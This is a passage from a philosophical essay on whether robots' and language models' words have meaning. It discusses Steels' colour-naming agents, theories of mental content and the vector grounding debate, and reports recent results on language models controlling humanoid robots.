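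Di Paolo had earlier simulated a robot with an internal standard of this sort, and he returned to the model in 2010. The robot moved towards lights, and each of its artificial neurons had a normal range of activity. Whenever a neuron left this range, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, which reversed its view. The robot moved away from the lights at first, and this disturbed its neurons. The connections kept changing until the neurons' activity settled, and the robot could eventually approach lights again, although nobody had prepared it for the swap.

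The robot's internal condition thus showed that something had gone wrong. But Di Paolo had selected robots that both approached lights and kept their neurons stable, so he had created the link between the two. The robot would also have continued to exist even if its neurons had never become stable.

### A childhood instead of a life

Zlatev defended a more hopeful view in 2001. He agreed with Searle that meaningful language requires intentionality, but saw no good reason to think that only biological systems can have it. He conjectured that a robot might be capable of meaning if it had a body like ours, interacted with its surroundings as we do and went through a similar development. In that development, physical interaction with the environment matters most at first, then social interaction, then language.

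Zlatev's proposal explains why the foragers and the colour agents are unconvincing. Even if something were at stake for them, they would have little history of interacting with the world. A child who says "milk" has drunk it, spilled it, asked for it and heard others refuse it. Theories that derive content from function also appeal to history, though mainly to the history that gave a state its function.

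However, children take part in this history because they want things. They cry when they are hungry, and they learn many of their words while trying to get food, toys or attention. If Zlatev's robot must resemble a child in this respect too, it needs something at stake, and his view is closer to the enactive one than it first appears. If it need not, the robot would go through the stages of childhood without caring whether anyone fed it or paid attention to it, and it is doubtful that its development would resemble a child's. Curiosity could provide some motivation, but the curious robots described earlier lose nothing when they stop learning, so it is unclear whether their curiosity gives them a stake in anything.

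The neuroscientist Anil Seth revived, in a 2025 article on what he calls biological naturalism, the question of whether a mind requires life. He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that computation alone is unlikely to produce it, however intelligent the system. Functionalists respond, much as Steels did to Searle, that the organisation of a process matters, not the material that carries it out.

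Seth's argument concerns consciousness, so it bears on meaning only if understanding has to be conscious. Müller thinks it does, at least for his hard problem, because he considers the experience of understanding an elementary part of what we call understanding. Someone who thinks a state can be meaningful without being conscious could agree with Seth and still hold that a robot's words have meaning for the robot.

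### Goals without symbols

Even if having something at stake is necessary for meaning, it is not sufficient. Müller, for example, credits plants with goals but not with meanings. A plant can succeed or fail at growing towards the light, but it has no sign for light that it could misapply. Froese and Ziemke also claim only that self-production and adaptivity are necessary for intentional agency, and they expect to add further conditions. So for meaning, an agent needs both something to lose and signs whose use affects whether that thing is lost.

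| System | What failure costs the individual | Signs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Colour agent that learns | a lower score for a word or category | words it invents or adopts |
| Simulated forager | fewer offspring | calls with meanings fixed by the designers |
| Steels' Lego vehicle | a flat battery | no words |
| Plant | death | none |

Steels has worked on both requirements, but with different robots. The Lego vehicles he built before the language games needed to keep themselves charged and could fail to do so, but they did not communicate about this need.

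Someone could combine the two by building vehicles that can reach the charging station only if they understand each other's words for its location. A hearer that misunderstood would then lose energy as well as a point. Froese and Ziemke would reply that a vehicle with a flat battery is still the same vehicle and only needs recharging. Even so, the words would help the vehicles recharge as well as win the game.

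## Whether the categories have intentional content

If a robotic vehicle misunderstood a word, missed its charging station and ran out of energy, it would lose something by its mistake. But it would have made a mistake only if the word was about the charging station. Someone can accept that a robot makes its own categories, and even that it has something to lose, and still hold that the categories only sort things and are not about anything.

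### More than reliable sorting

A coin-sorting machine drops a steel washer into the slot for ten-pence pieces if the washer is the right size. The owner will call this an error, but the machine sorts by size and the size was right. Intentional content requires three things that the coin sorter lacks:

- **The state can be wrong.** According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation.
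- **It is about one thing and not another.** A belief about ten-pence pieces is not a belief about round metal objects of that size, even if the believer can't tell them apart.
- **It presents that thing in a certain way.** The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, but someone can admire the evening star without knowing that it is also the morning star.

Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning, only one of which allows for error. Colleen's spots mean that she has measles only if she does have measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen has measles" means the same thing whether she is ill or well. To have content, a robot's category must be capable of error, as the sentence is, but it must not get its meaning from a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, anyone who built a genuinely thinking robot would have to design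 it so that purely physical conditions gave some of its inner components content.

Philosophers have proposed several conditions for having intentional content, and we can test them on a colour agent's category for red and its word for it, "bado". None of these conditions is generally accepted, so if the agent fails one, the condition itself may be wrong.

### Whatever triggers the category

The simplest proposal is that a category means whatever triggers it. An agent that categorises colours assigns each colour to the category with the highest response, however weak, so on this proposal its red category means any colour the agent assigns to it.

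If a category means whatever triggers it, the agent can never be wrong. In the earlier example, an agent with categories for red, green and blue put a yellow chip in the green category. On this view, that category means "green or yellow", so the agent classified the chip correctly. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In the kind of example he used, a person sees a fox in poor light and takes it for a dog. If foxes can trigger the person's mental symbol for dogs, the symbol means "dog or fox", and the person made no mistake.

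Some things trigger the robots' categories that nobody would want to include in the categories' meaning. The Talking Heads software mistook patches of reflected light for objects, so an agent's category for light shapes would mean "light shape or reflection". An agent that knows the word "bado" activates its red category when another agent says it, so that category would also mean "someone has just said 'bado'". A red chip triggers the category through the light from the chip and the three numbers that the program calculates, and the theory gives no reason to choose the chip over the light or the numbers as what the category means.

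One remedy is to count only what triggers a state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This might exclude the fox and the reflections. It doesn't help with the yellow chip, because viewing conditions in the colour simulation are always perfect. Every agent receives the same laboratory measurement of the chip, and the yellow is still put in the green category.

A wide category is not always a mistake, however. As Steels and Belpaeme point out, many cultures have a single category for green and blue. A theory of content has to distinguish a category that properly covers two colours from a category for one colour that the agent wrongly applies to another, even though the same colours trigger both.

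### A job that the category can fail to do

Teleosemantic theories, on which a state's content depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning, offer a way to draw this distinction. A function in this sense comes from a thing's history, so a thing can have a function it fails to perform. For example, a person's pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from doing so, because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands for secreting it.

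Fred Dretske applied this idea to states that carry information. In his theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and learning can supply the function. Applied to the colour agent, the account runs as follows:

1. The red category indicates red, because it wins when a red chip is in view and hardly ever otherwise.
2. When it wins, the agent does something, such as uttering "bado" or pointing to a chip.
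3. If the game succeeds, the agent strengthens the category, and categories that contribute to no successes fade.
4. The category therefore persists because it indicated red, which gives it the job of indicating red.
5. If it later wins for a chip that isn't red, it fails at its job, and the agent has misclassified the chip.

Natural selection works on organisms that reproduce, whereas a colour agent only keeps some of its categories and loses others. Justin Garson argues that such differential retention should also count as selection, so that connections in a brain could acquire functions as they compete to survive. If he is right, the agents' categories could acquire functions too.

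The learning rule gives a reason to count it as a mistake to classify the yellow chip as green. Each success adds weight in proportion to the category's response, so a green chip 10 units from the centre adds about 0.6, while the yellow chip, 71 units away, adds about a hundred-billionth. The green category persists almost entirely because of its successes with green chips, so indicating yellow is not part of its function, even though it is the category selected for yellow chips.

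But the green category's function can change if an agent with a good record responds to its failure by adding a unit centred on yellow to the category. Successes with yellow then strengthen the category as much as successes with green, and it becomes a proper category for both. The rule for words is different, since the agents add 0.1 to a link after any success, however poorly the chip fits. Agents without a separate yellow category could therefore use their word for green successfully for yellows. It seems right to say that the word would then come to mean both, even though the category linked to it still has the narrower function.

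Teleosemantics also explains why the origin of a category should matter to its meaning, which Steels assumes but does not show. Suppose a programmer copied the numbers of an experienced agent by hand into a new one. The two would behave identically, but the new agent's categories would have no history of success, only the function the programmer intended. A theory of original intentionality can't rest on functions that depend on somebody's intentions, because it would then explain one case of aboutness by another. The experienced agent has a better claim to original intentionality, since nobody intended it to have a category centred on that particular red. Its claim is imperfect, because the designers decided what counts as success, and someone might compare them to breeders who intend the outcome of selection in general terms. The theory also implies that two machines that behave identically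 could differ in whether their words mean anything, which many people find hard to accept.

Learned function does little to settle whether the category is about the chip or about the three numbers, because the two always go together in the simulation and explain the successes equally well. Vogt's mobile robots successfully used one word for many different readings of the same light, so there is more reason to think the word is about a thing in the world than to think any of the categories it names is.

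### What the hearer adds

Ruth Millikan, another founder of teleosemantics, places more weight on what uses a state than on what produces it. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them, including lead pellets. The frog's stomach uses what the snap catches, and only food has ever benefited it. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the snap is therefore about food, and a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

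In the guessing game, the hearer is the user. Pointing to the chip that best fits its category for "bado" has led to success when that chip was the topic, so the utterance has something like the content "the topic is the red one here", which is true or false of a scene. This is more than Dretske's account gives the agents, because the word is part of a claim about what is in view and not just a label for a region of colour space. The standard for the speaker's word is also partly outside the speaker, whose own sorting can't guarantee that what it says is true.

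Millikan also holds that functions can come from the selection of memes, units of culture that people copy from one another. The words fit this account, since agents copy them and the successful ones spread, as "bado" did at the expense of "kimu". A newly invented word has no such history. Millikan allows new things to take their functions from the mechanism that produces them, but here that mechanism is a routine the designers wrote to make names. A new word would at first have only a borrowed function, and would acquire its own as the agents used it.

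Most philosophers who defend causal theories assume that thoughts have content first and pass it on to words. They point out that infants seem to think before they speak. Some recent work on animal signals, such as the cries vervet monkeys give when they see an eagle or a snake, drops this assumption and treats signals as having content that does not derive from the content of the animals' mental states. Someone could likewise hold that "bado" has content because of what speakers and hearers achieve with it, even if the agents' internal categories have none.

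### A chip on the border

Steels and Belpaeme compare the games that fail over a borderline chip to people arguing about the colour of a shirt. We can work out such a case with invented numbers. Suppose that three of the agents' prototypes lie along a line that runs from green through blue to purple, and that we measure positions on it in the units of the colour space:

| | Green | Blue | Purple |
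|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's prototypes | 0 | 50 | 110 |
| Hearer's prototypes | 10 | 60 | 120 |

The topic lies at 30. Another chip lies at 85, and the other two are a red and a yellow, far from all three prototypes. If all the categories have the same weight, each agent assigns a chip to the nearest prototype. For the speaker, the topic is the only blue chip in view, so it utters its word for blue. The hearer would call the topic green, but it interprets the word by looking for the chip that best fits its own category for blue. The topic is 30 units from the hearer's blue prototype and produces a response of 0.011, while the chip at 85 is only 25 units away and produces 0.044, so the hearer points to the wrong chip.

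Without the chip at 85, the hearer would have pointed to the topic, because nothing else in view was close to blue. The game would have succeeded, and both agents would have strengthened their links even though they disagreed about the colour. Such differences can therefore go unnoticed until a particular scene exposes them.

If a category means whatever triggers it, neither agent was wrong. Each used "blue" correctly in its own sense, and they only misunderstood each other. On Dretske's account too, both categories did their job of sorting colours. The links between the word and the categories failed to get the hearer to the topic, so the program weakens the link in both agents. But this failure is not enough to make anything false, since a tool such as a hammer can also fail at its job without misrepresenting anything.

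On Millikan's account, the speaker's utterance was false, because the word works when the topic is the chip that best fits the hearer's blue, and this topic was not. But if the agents had swapped roles and the old hearer had called the chip at 85 blue, its partner would have pointed to the chip at 30, and the old hearer would have been in error. The account therefore assigns the error to whichever agent speaks. The rules of the game treat the speaker's choice of topic as the standard, but that choice determines only which chip was the topic, not what colour it was.

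When people misunderstand each other, they can often check something besides how they use words. Steels imagines asking for the wine at dinner and receiving the vinegar. He says both people learn that a bottle of vinegar can look like a bottle of wine, and both tighten their ways of recognising the two. Anyone in doubt can taste what is in the bottle. The colour agents have no equivalent of tasting, so they can only compare how they use the word.

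### Bright, yellow and "gavagai"

Agents can also communicate successfully for a long time while some use a word for "bright" and others use it for "yellow", until a bright blue object reveals the difference.

The theory that a category means whatever triggers it handles this case well. An agent that links the word to brightness would respond to a bright blue object, whereas one that links it to yellow would not. The word therefore has a definite meaning for each agent even before such an object appears, although the two meanings differ. Theories that rely on past success make the meaning less definite, because every success so far involved something both bright and yellow, and either property explains the successes. According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, this is the main objection to such theories, since contents that depend on indeterminate functions are indeterminate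 too.

The agents can at least reduce the indeterminacy. After enough games with bright blue objects, they settle on one meaning. The word then has a history of failing in one sense and succeeding in the other, so its function is no longer neutral between them. This happens only for distinctions that some scene brings out, which is why "down" kept three meanings in the Talking Heads experiment.

Steels and Belpaeme relate the example to the philosopher W. V. Quine's puzzle about a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "hopping", or a temporal slice of a four-dimensional rabbit. The linguist can test for "hopping", as for "bright", by waiting until a rabbit sits still. No such test exists for the slice, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a slice of one, and vice versa.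 A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* makes the same complaint about theories based on information or function, arguing that any natural relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and attached parts of cows.

The guessing game therefore solves the easier half of Quine's puzzle. No number of games would show that "bado" names red chips and not momentary slices or attached parts of red chips. Quine drew his conclusion about human languages, so the problem isn't specific to robots. But people can ask whether this is the same rabbit as yesterday's, or how many rabbits there are, and these questions at least seem to be evidence that their word names whole rabbits. The colour agents have no words for sameness or number, and their games end after one look.

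The third requirement on content, the way in which a state presents its object, raises a similar difficulty. The Talking Heads agents can pick out the same triangle as the red one or as the left one, which is a modest form of presenting a thing in different ways. They can do this only because red things are not always on the left. Two ways of thinking that always pick out the same things, as with the two names for Venus, would lead to the same successes and failures in every game. Teleological theories give little help here because they usually explain what a state refers to, not how it presents it.

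### Whether everyone can be wrong

A lone agent that decides for itself when a sign applies has no independent check on its decisions. Wittgenstein argued that in such a case whatever seems right to the speaker is right, so it makes no sense to speak of being right. A population can supply the missing standard. Steels holds that convention alone establishes the meaning of a symbol. If nine agents in ten would call a chip on the border between green and blue "green," the tenth departs from the convention by calling it "blue," whatever its own categories are like. If the population splits evenly, there is no correct answer, as with some borderline cases in human color naming.

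The convention is only approximate. Steels thinks that no two individuals ever link words, categories and things in exactly the same way, and that the most we can hope for is enough agreement to act together. That agreement still provides a standard in clear cases, because the categories of agents in one population differ so little that most chips will have an undisputed name.

But if the convention sets the standard, the whole population can't be mistaken. If all ten agents call a chip "bado", then it is "bado". This seems acceptable for the boundaries between colours. Steels and Belpaeme's separate populations divided the colours differently, and nobody would say that any of them was wrong. It is less acceptable for most other words. A whole village can mistake a vein of pyrite for gold, and a test would show that everyone was wrong.

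The reflections in the Talking Heads experiment show that the agents had no way to find out that something they had taken for a shape was only a patch of light. If every agent in Paris had taken the same patch for a shape, named it and pointed to it, the games would have succeeded, even though we would say that there was no shape there. The agents could only look at shapes and point to them, and for those purposes the patch was as good as a real shape. People can tell that it is a reflection because they can touch the board or switch off the lamp.

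On a theory of learned function, a whole population can sometimes be wrong. Robots might learn their colour words in daylight, for example, and then have to use them under an orange lamp. White chips would look yellow to all of them, and they would all use the word for yellow and understand each other. They would all be mistaken if the word's job is to pick out yellow chips, but not if its job is to pick out chips that give yellow sensor readings, and the successes in daylight fit both descriptions. If, as some philosophers hold, only recent selection determines a function, the error would not last, because after many successful games under the lamp the word's recent history would favour white chips that look yellow.

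| What fixes the meaning | Can one agent be wrong? | Does a word have one meaning while "bright" and "yellow" always coincide? | Can the whole population be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever triggers the category | no | yes, for each agent | no |
| Job learned through success | yes | no | for a time, if the job concerns chips and not readings |
| The hearer's use of the word | yes, even if it sorted the chip in its usual way | no | on the same condition |
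| Convention | yes | no | no |

No row has the answers we would expect for human words such as "wine". The agents come closest under the theories of learned function, which allow for error but not for much precision about what the error concerns.

### Agents that check themselves

Some philosophers think a state lacks intentional content if only an observer can tell when it is wrong. Fodor contrasted Macbeth, who can find out that the dagger he sees isn't there, with the frog, which keeps snapping at pellets and can never find out that they aren't flies.

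In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski use errors of this kind to argue for mental representation. They imagine Alice, a student who waits at a bus stop because she remembers that the bus comes at 9:05. The company cancelled the service the day before, so her waiting is useless, but she is not irrational. To explain her failure, we therefore have to say that she misrepresents her situation. The same holds for a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already removed.

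The hearer at the border chip resembles Alice. It followed a procedure that usually works and still pointed to the wrong chip. If the explanation carries over, the hearer misrepresented its situation, and the content of its error was that the chip it pointed to was the topic. This may be the clearest candidate for a false state in the experiment, because the speaker had picked a different chip, regardless of where blue ends. However, Bielecka and Miłkowski's argument applies only to agents that pursue goals, so anyone who denies that the game matters to the hearer can reject the comparison.

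Bielecka and Miłkowski also ask how a system responds to its errors. A system can correct itself by simple negative feedback, as a thermostat does, without being sensitive to the content of its states. More complex systems check a model against several sources of information and revise it if they disagree. In an earlier chapter, *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, they call this checking for coherence and argue that it makes the truth or falsity of a representation causally relevant to what the system does. According to Bielecka's doctoral thesis, *Znaczenie pojęcia błędnych reprezentacji w teoriach reprezentacji umysłowych*, a system that can't detect errors in its own representations doesn't represent at all.

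The colour agents pass only part of this test. In a discrimination game, an agent notices without help that its category fails to separate the topic from another chip, but this shows that the category was too coarse for the scene, not that it was false of anything. After a failed guessing game, the hearer learns that it picked the wrong chip and lowers a score. The hearer is closer to the thermostat than to Macbeth, because it has one signal, one response and no second source to consult, and it doesn't work out whether the speaker used the word unusually, its own category was at fault, or it saw the chip badly.

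Requiring error detection for representation may be too strong. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that the requirement is unmotivated and that theories adopting it can't accommodate the representations others have proposed to explain visual illusions. It is also odd to deny that a frog represents anything merely because it never learns from snapping at pellets. A more moderate view is that error detection is evidence of content and makes the content more definite. If a system corrects the mistakes that one interpretation predicts, that interpretation gains support over its rivals.

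If the requirement does hold, meeting it is an engineering problem. Coherence checking is purely computational and presupposes no meaning, so a programmer could add it without supplying the agents with contents. A humanoid robot that detected a possible misreading could walk round the table and look at the sample from the other side before changing its categories. The robots in the colour game are physically able to do this but have no routine for it.

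### Skill without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the assumption, shared by all of these theories, that skilled behaviour requires content. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, they take a more extreme position than the enactivists in the previous section, arguing that basic minds have no content and that only minds that have grown up within a culture and its practices have it.

Their main argument, which they call the Hard Problem of Content, is that nobody has explained in natural terms how a state could be true, accurate or about something. Roberts (2013), in a review also titled *Radicalizing Enactivism*, summarises the case by saying that we can tell from a reliable match between an inner state and the world when the state will occur, but not what it "says". If so, nature contains no meanings for a system to pick up, and theories such as Dretske's begin from information that has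 no content. Theories that stress the user of a state have a different weakness, which is that biology can specify what a frog's snapping is directed at, but not whether the frog takes it as food, as a fly or as a small dark thing.

Hutto and Myin see a pure version of Millikan's approach as close to their own. They accept that organisms respond to things and strive for them, and they regard this as directedness without truth or reference. On this view, a colour agent would have become skilled at responding to reds, but its category would have no content that could be false. The agent's record in the games can't be used to refute this description, because it would be the same whether or not the category had such content.

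The categories of Steels's agents might still have content because the agents share words that they learned to use by taking part in a practice with others. The abstract of Hutto and Myin's book ascribes content to "enculturated, scaffolded minds", and a population that maintains a vocabulary across generations of agents has a little culture. But Hutto and Myin mean people with substantial conceptual abilities, and an agent whose whole language consists of single names for colours would probably not qualify.

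It is hard to be more precise because Hutto and Myin explain little about how language produces content. Roberts objects that they hold other theories to high standards that they don't apply to their own account of linguistic minds. He also finds it hard to see how an animal could suffer an illusion if perception has no content. The first objection also weakens their case against the agents. If learning a public language can turn contentless responses into contentful ones, we need to know which part of the learning does this before we can say that the guessing game lacks that part.

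### Understanding and organisation

Searle would regard all these theories as irrelevant. If he were inside a colour agent, as he imagined himself inside the robot in his answer to the robot reply, he would receive triples of numbers, work out responses with pencil and paper, send out "bado" when the rules required it, and add or subtract 0.1 according to the result. He might notice that "bado" goes with numbers near 50, 60 and 30, but he would not know that the numbers described colours.

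This shows that the man doesn't understand the word, but none of the theories of content implies that he would. On all of them, "bado" is about red because of its connections to red things or its history of use, and neither depends on what any one part of the system knows. No single neuron in Searle's brain knows what "red" means either. Müller makes the related point that, in the original argument, the symbol manipulator's failure to understand Chinese doesn't imply that the whole system fails to understand it, even if the system includes cameras and microphones.

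So Searle's answer does not refute the robot reply, but defenders of robots must still explain how the whole understands when the part that handles the symbols does not. Müller restates the core of Searle's position without the man in the room. He argues that manipulating symbols by their form is not sufficient for meaning, that a computer does nothing else, and that a computer therefore will not acquire meaning. He thinks Steels' robots still only manipulate symbols in this way. A teleosemanticist would deny the second premise for a robot in a language game, since its symbols are also related to chips and partners, and these relations partly determine what the program does next.

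Steels's own answer addresses Searle's belief that intentionality depends on the brain's chemistry, which Steels considers the fundamental criticism. If Searle were right, experiments with robots would be pointless. Steels contrasts two kinds of explanation. The properties of oil and water explain why oil floats, but other things need a system explanation, in terms of parts and the processes between them. He argues that biology has moved towards system explanations. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith held that the genetic system is best understood in terms of information, and the neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Giulio Tononi explained consciousness by the way networks in the brain coordinate, without appeal to a special substance. Steels offers the agents' networks of scored links, and the way these change as the agents talk, as another system explanation.

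Steels is right that Searle gives little reason to expect a special substance, but the Chinese room argument doesn't depend on one. An explanation in terms of organisation could be the right kind and still be incomplete. To answer the argument, Steels would have to show that this particular organisation gives states content. The success of the games can't show that by itself. He would do better to rely on learned function, which connects success to content and requires no special material.

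Searle's account of meaning requires more than function can provide. As Müller summarises it, to mean what I say is to try to get someone else to recognise my intentions. Grice explained speaker's meaning in much the same way. When a colour agent utters "bado" and its partner points to a chip, the speaker has no representation of the partner's mind, so it can't intend the partner to recognise anything. The robot dogs that work out what the other dog can see have taken a small step towards such intentions, since they represent another's point of view, but they don't represent what the other dog means.

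Müller's hard grounding problem includes the experience of understanding. The theories of function don't address it, because an agent's categories would have the same functions whether or not the agent experienced seeing red. Steels' agents have made progress on the easy problem, since they use words to direct one another's attention and correct those words when they fail. But someone who holds that content requires conscious understanding has no reason to change their mind about the robots, however well they play the language games.

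## Taking words over from people instead of inventing them

Most AI systems now learn words from people's writing, pictures and demonstrations, an approach that Steels ruled out as a solution to the grounding problem. They had nothing like a childhood, yet they can do far more with words than any robot described so far.

A language model learns from a very large body of text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens. It represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and uses the vectors of the preceding tokens to estimate which token comes next. Training adjusts the model's connections to make the actual next token more probable. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A vision-language-action model,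 which maps images and instructions to a robot's movements, typically builds on a model that has already learned from text and pictures. To teach it a task, somebody operates the robot remotely through the task hundreds of times and the model learns from the recordings, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. The robot therefore starts with the word "cup" as people use it, and the demonstrations connect the word to movements of an arm.

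### Competence without a childhood

Google DeepMind announced its latest model of this kind on 10 November 2026, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, called it the company's most capable. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots used it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany to pick up loose metal brackets, sort them and place them in containers. They succeeded 96% of the time, though the project is still a proof of concept. A separate model managed the sequence of work. Humanoids commonly use one model to make a plan and a second to turn it into low-level commands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

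General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, keeping only the notes and programs it wrote, and was then scored on ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

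Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two general language models above every system designed specifically to control robots. The language models still have trouble handling objects. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes a simulated contest in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. When the researchers added a hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it with both hands. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves and did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

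Zlatev and Balkenius thought that true intelligence requires a body, a place in the world and a long development. This has become hard to defend as a claim about what machines can do. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a vision-language-action model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. Such models do depend on other people's development, since the people who wrote the text had washed dishes and the operators guided the arms with their own hands. But this also means that a robot can acquire a skill from somebody else's history. The failures with dishes and laundry are roughly what an advocate of embodiment would expect, though such predictions have not lasted well. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had expected that robots would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but they did both by vision alone.

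None of this bears directly on whether the words mean anything to the machine, since Searle granted from the start that a program might answer as well as a native speaker. The results do weaken Steels' appeal to success in the games, because robots that learn words from people now do better than robots that invent their own.

### The vector grounding problem

Harnad aimed his argument at systems that manipulate symbols with arbitrary shapes. A language model calculates with vectors, whose positions are not arbitrary because they reflect how people use words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this by itself makes no difference, since a system that can only relate vectors to other vectors is no better off than the learner with a Chinese dictionary. They illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus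 taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them. It has never seen a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing beyond what the castaways read into them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the debate has gone astray because people use "grounding" for five different things. Applied to the colour agents and to a language model that has learned only from text, the distinctions come out roughly as follows:

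| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Colour agents | Text-only language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | disputed | disputed |
| Sensorimotor | a word and the system's own sensory or motor representations | yes | no |
| Relational | a word and other words | no | yes |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of what was said | yes, by pointing and confirming | partly, in conversation |
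| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts | no | arguably, in what it retains from text |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other four kinds connect representations only with one another. The same objection applies to Harnad's own solution. Linking the word "horse" to a stored image of horses helps only if the image is about horses, and one still has to explain why it is.

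They support this with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, an implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. If engineers trained a network on the recordings of millions of people until it could predict what came next, the network would have all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could require. But like a language model, it would have learned from records of others' dealings with the world. The two would differ only in how much their records preserve.

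Language models can pick up from people's writing some of the order among colours that Steels and Belpaeme built into their agents. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the arrangement of colour words inside language models corresponds to CIELAB, the colour space those agents used. In another study, Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, and it then produced good codes for names that were not among the examples.

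Matching structure is not enough for reference, since many coherent systems of representations are possible and something has to tie one of them to our world. For this Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to the theories on which content depends on causes and acquired functions. Their argument for text-trained models goes roughly like this:

1. People write about fire partly because they have met with fire, so the patterns in their writing carry information about it.
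2. A model that learns to predict this writing develops internal states that carry some of the same information.
3. To have content as well, the states need a function that they can fail to perform.
4. In RLHF, people reward answers for being accurate as well as well written, and the training preserves the states that produce such answers.
5. Those states thereby acquire the function of tracking facts about the world, and they misrepresent when they fail to.

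On this account, neither a body nor a camera is necessary or sufficient for reference. The case for reference is weaker when a system only learns to predict the next word, but prediction may be enough in limited domains. For example, one network learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, and researchers could work out from its internal states where the pieces stood.

The fourth step needs more support. Raters reward what they believe to be accurate, so a state that tracked their beliefs would have earned the same rewards as one that tracked the facts. The same uncertainty arose over whether the agents' word meant "bright" or "yellow", and here only cases in which the raters' beliefs differ from the facts can resolve it. Training on tasks whose results a program can check, such as whether a piece of code runs, provides some of these cases.

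*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. The question is fair, because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly do not claim that language models understand anything. They address Harnad's demand that words be linked to things, but leave aside his demand that the words mean something to the system.

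### Borrowed contact with the world

The philosopher Florin Cojocariu accepts nearly all the premises but rejects the conclusion. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023 according to the journal issue, though the article cites work from 2026), he grants that text carries traces of the world and that training selects some internal states over others, but he asks what it selects them for. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so its mistakes have consequences in the same world that the detector is about. A language model's training selects for suitable language. The raters who judge it have dealt with the world, but the model receives only their verdict on a piece of text.

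He also distinguishes two kinds of causal connection, writing that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". The frog's detector is coupled to the fly and stops firing when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a language model's internal states, but no fire is acting on them now. His example is settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" and "heavy" soon changes, because outside is now lethal and everything weighs less. The model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until somebody trains it on the settlers' writing.

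The example proves less than he wants. A settler who had heard nothing from Earth for ten years would have outdated beliefs about Earth, but they could be outdated only because they were still about Earth. Most of what people believe about distant places and past events has no ongoing connection to its subject. His point about who suffers the consequences of a mistake is stronger, but it is the enactivists' objection about stakes, and it doesn't depend on whether the training material was text.

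Cojocariu also holds that words have to be learned in a certain order. A child first encounters dogs, then hears "dog" while encountering them, and only later learns to use the word in general statements such as "dogs are mammals". He thinks that language models begin at this last stage and can't work backwards from it, and that adding a camera would not help, because a system that learns from large batches of data at once has no encounters of its own. The colour agents do somewhat better by this standard, because they encounter chips one game at a time and usually form categories before words. But he also requires that the encounters matter to the learner, and the colour agents fail this requirement, as language models do.

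He concludes that no test carried out in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. Tests with robots check physical results, such as whether a dish is in the rack or on the floor. They can show that a system's words now guide it to the right things, wherever the words came from, which goes some way towards the coupling he finds missing.

Harnad has a simpler reason for denying that language models understand. In *Language Writ Large* he says that ChatGPT lacks a direct sensorimotor connection between its words and the things they refer to, and that its verbal grounding is parasitic on the grounding of the people whose words it learned. He admits that he did not expect it to do so well. He tentatively suggests that language contains helpful regularities that show up only in enormous quantities of text, such as a resemblance between the structure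 of propositions and what they describe.

Research on dictionaries suggests that little direct grounding might be needed. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues (2016) treated dictionaries as networks in which each word has links from the words that define it. They found that about 1% of the words could define all the others. On Harnad's theory, a person who had learned that 1% through the senses could in principle learn the rest by description, as with the zebra. A language model has all of the definitions but has learned none of the words through the senses. Harnad agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about nearly everything that a language model does, but they disagree about whether other people's contact with the world can substitute for one's own.

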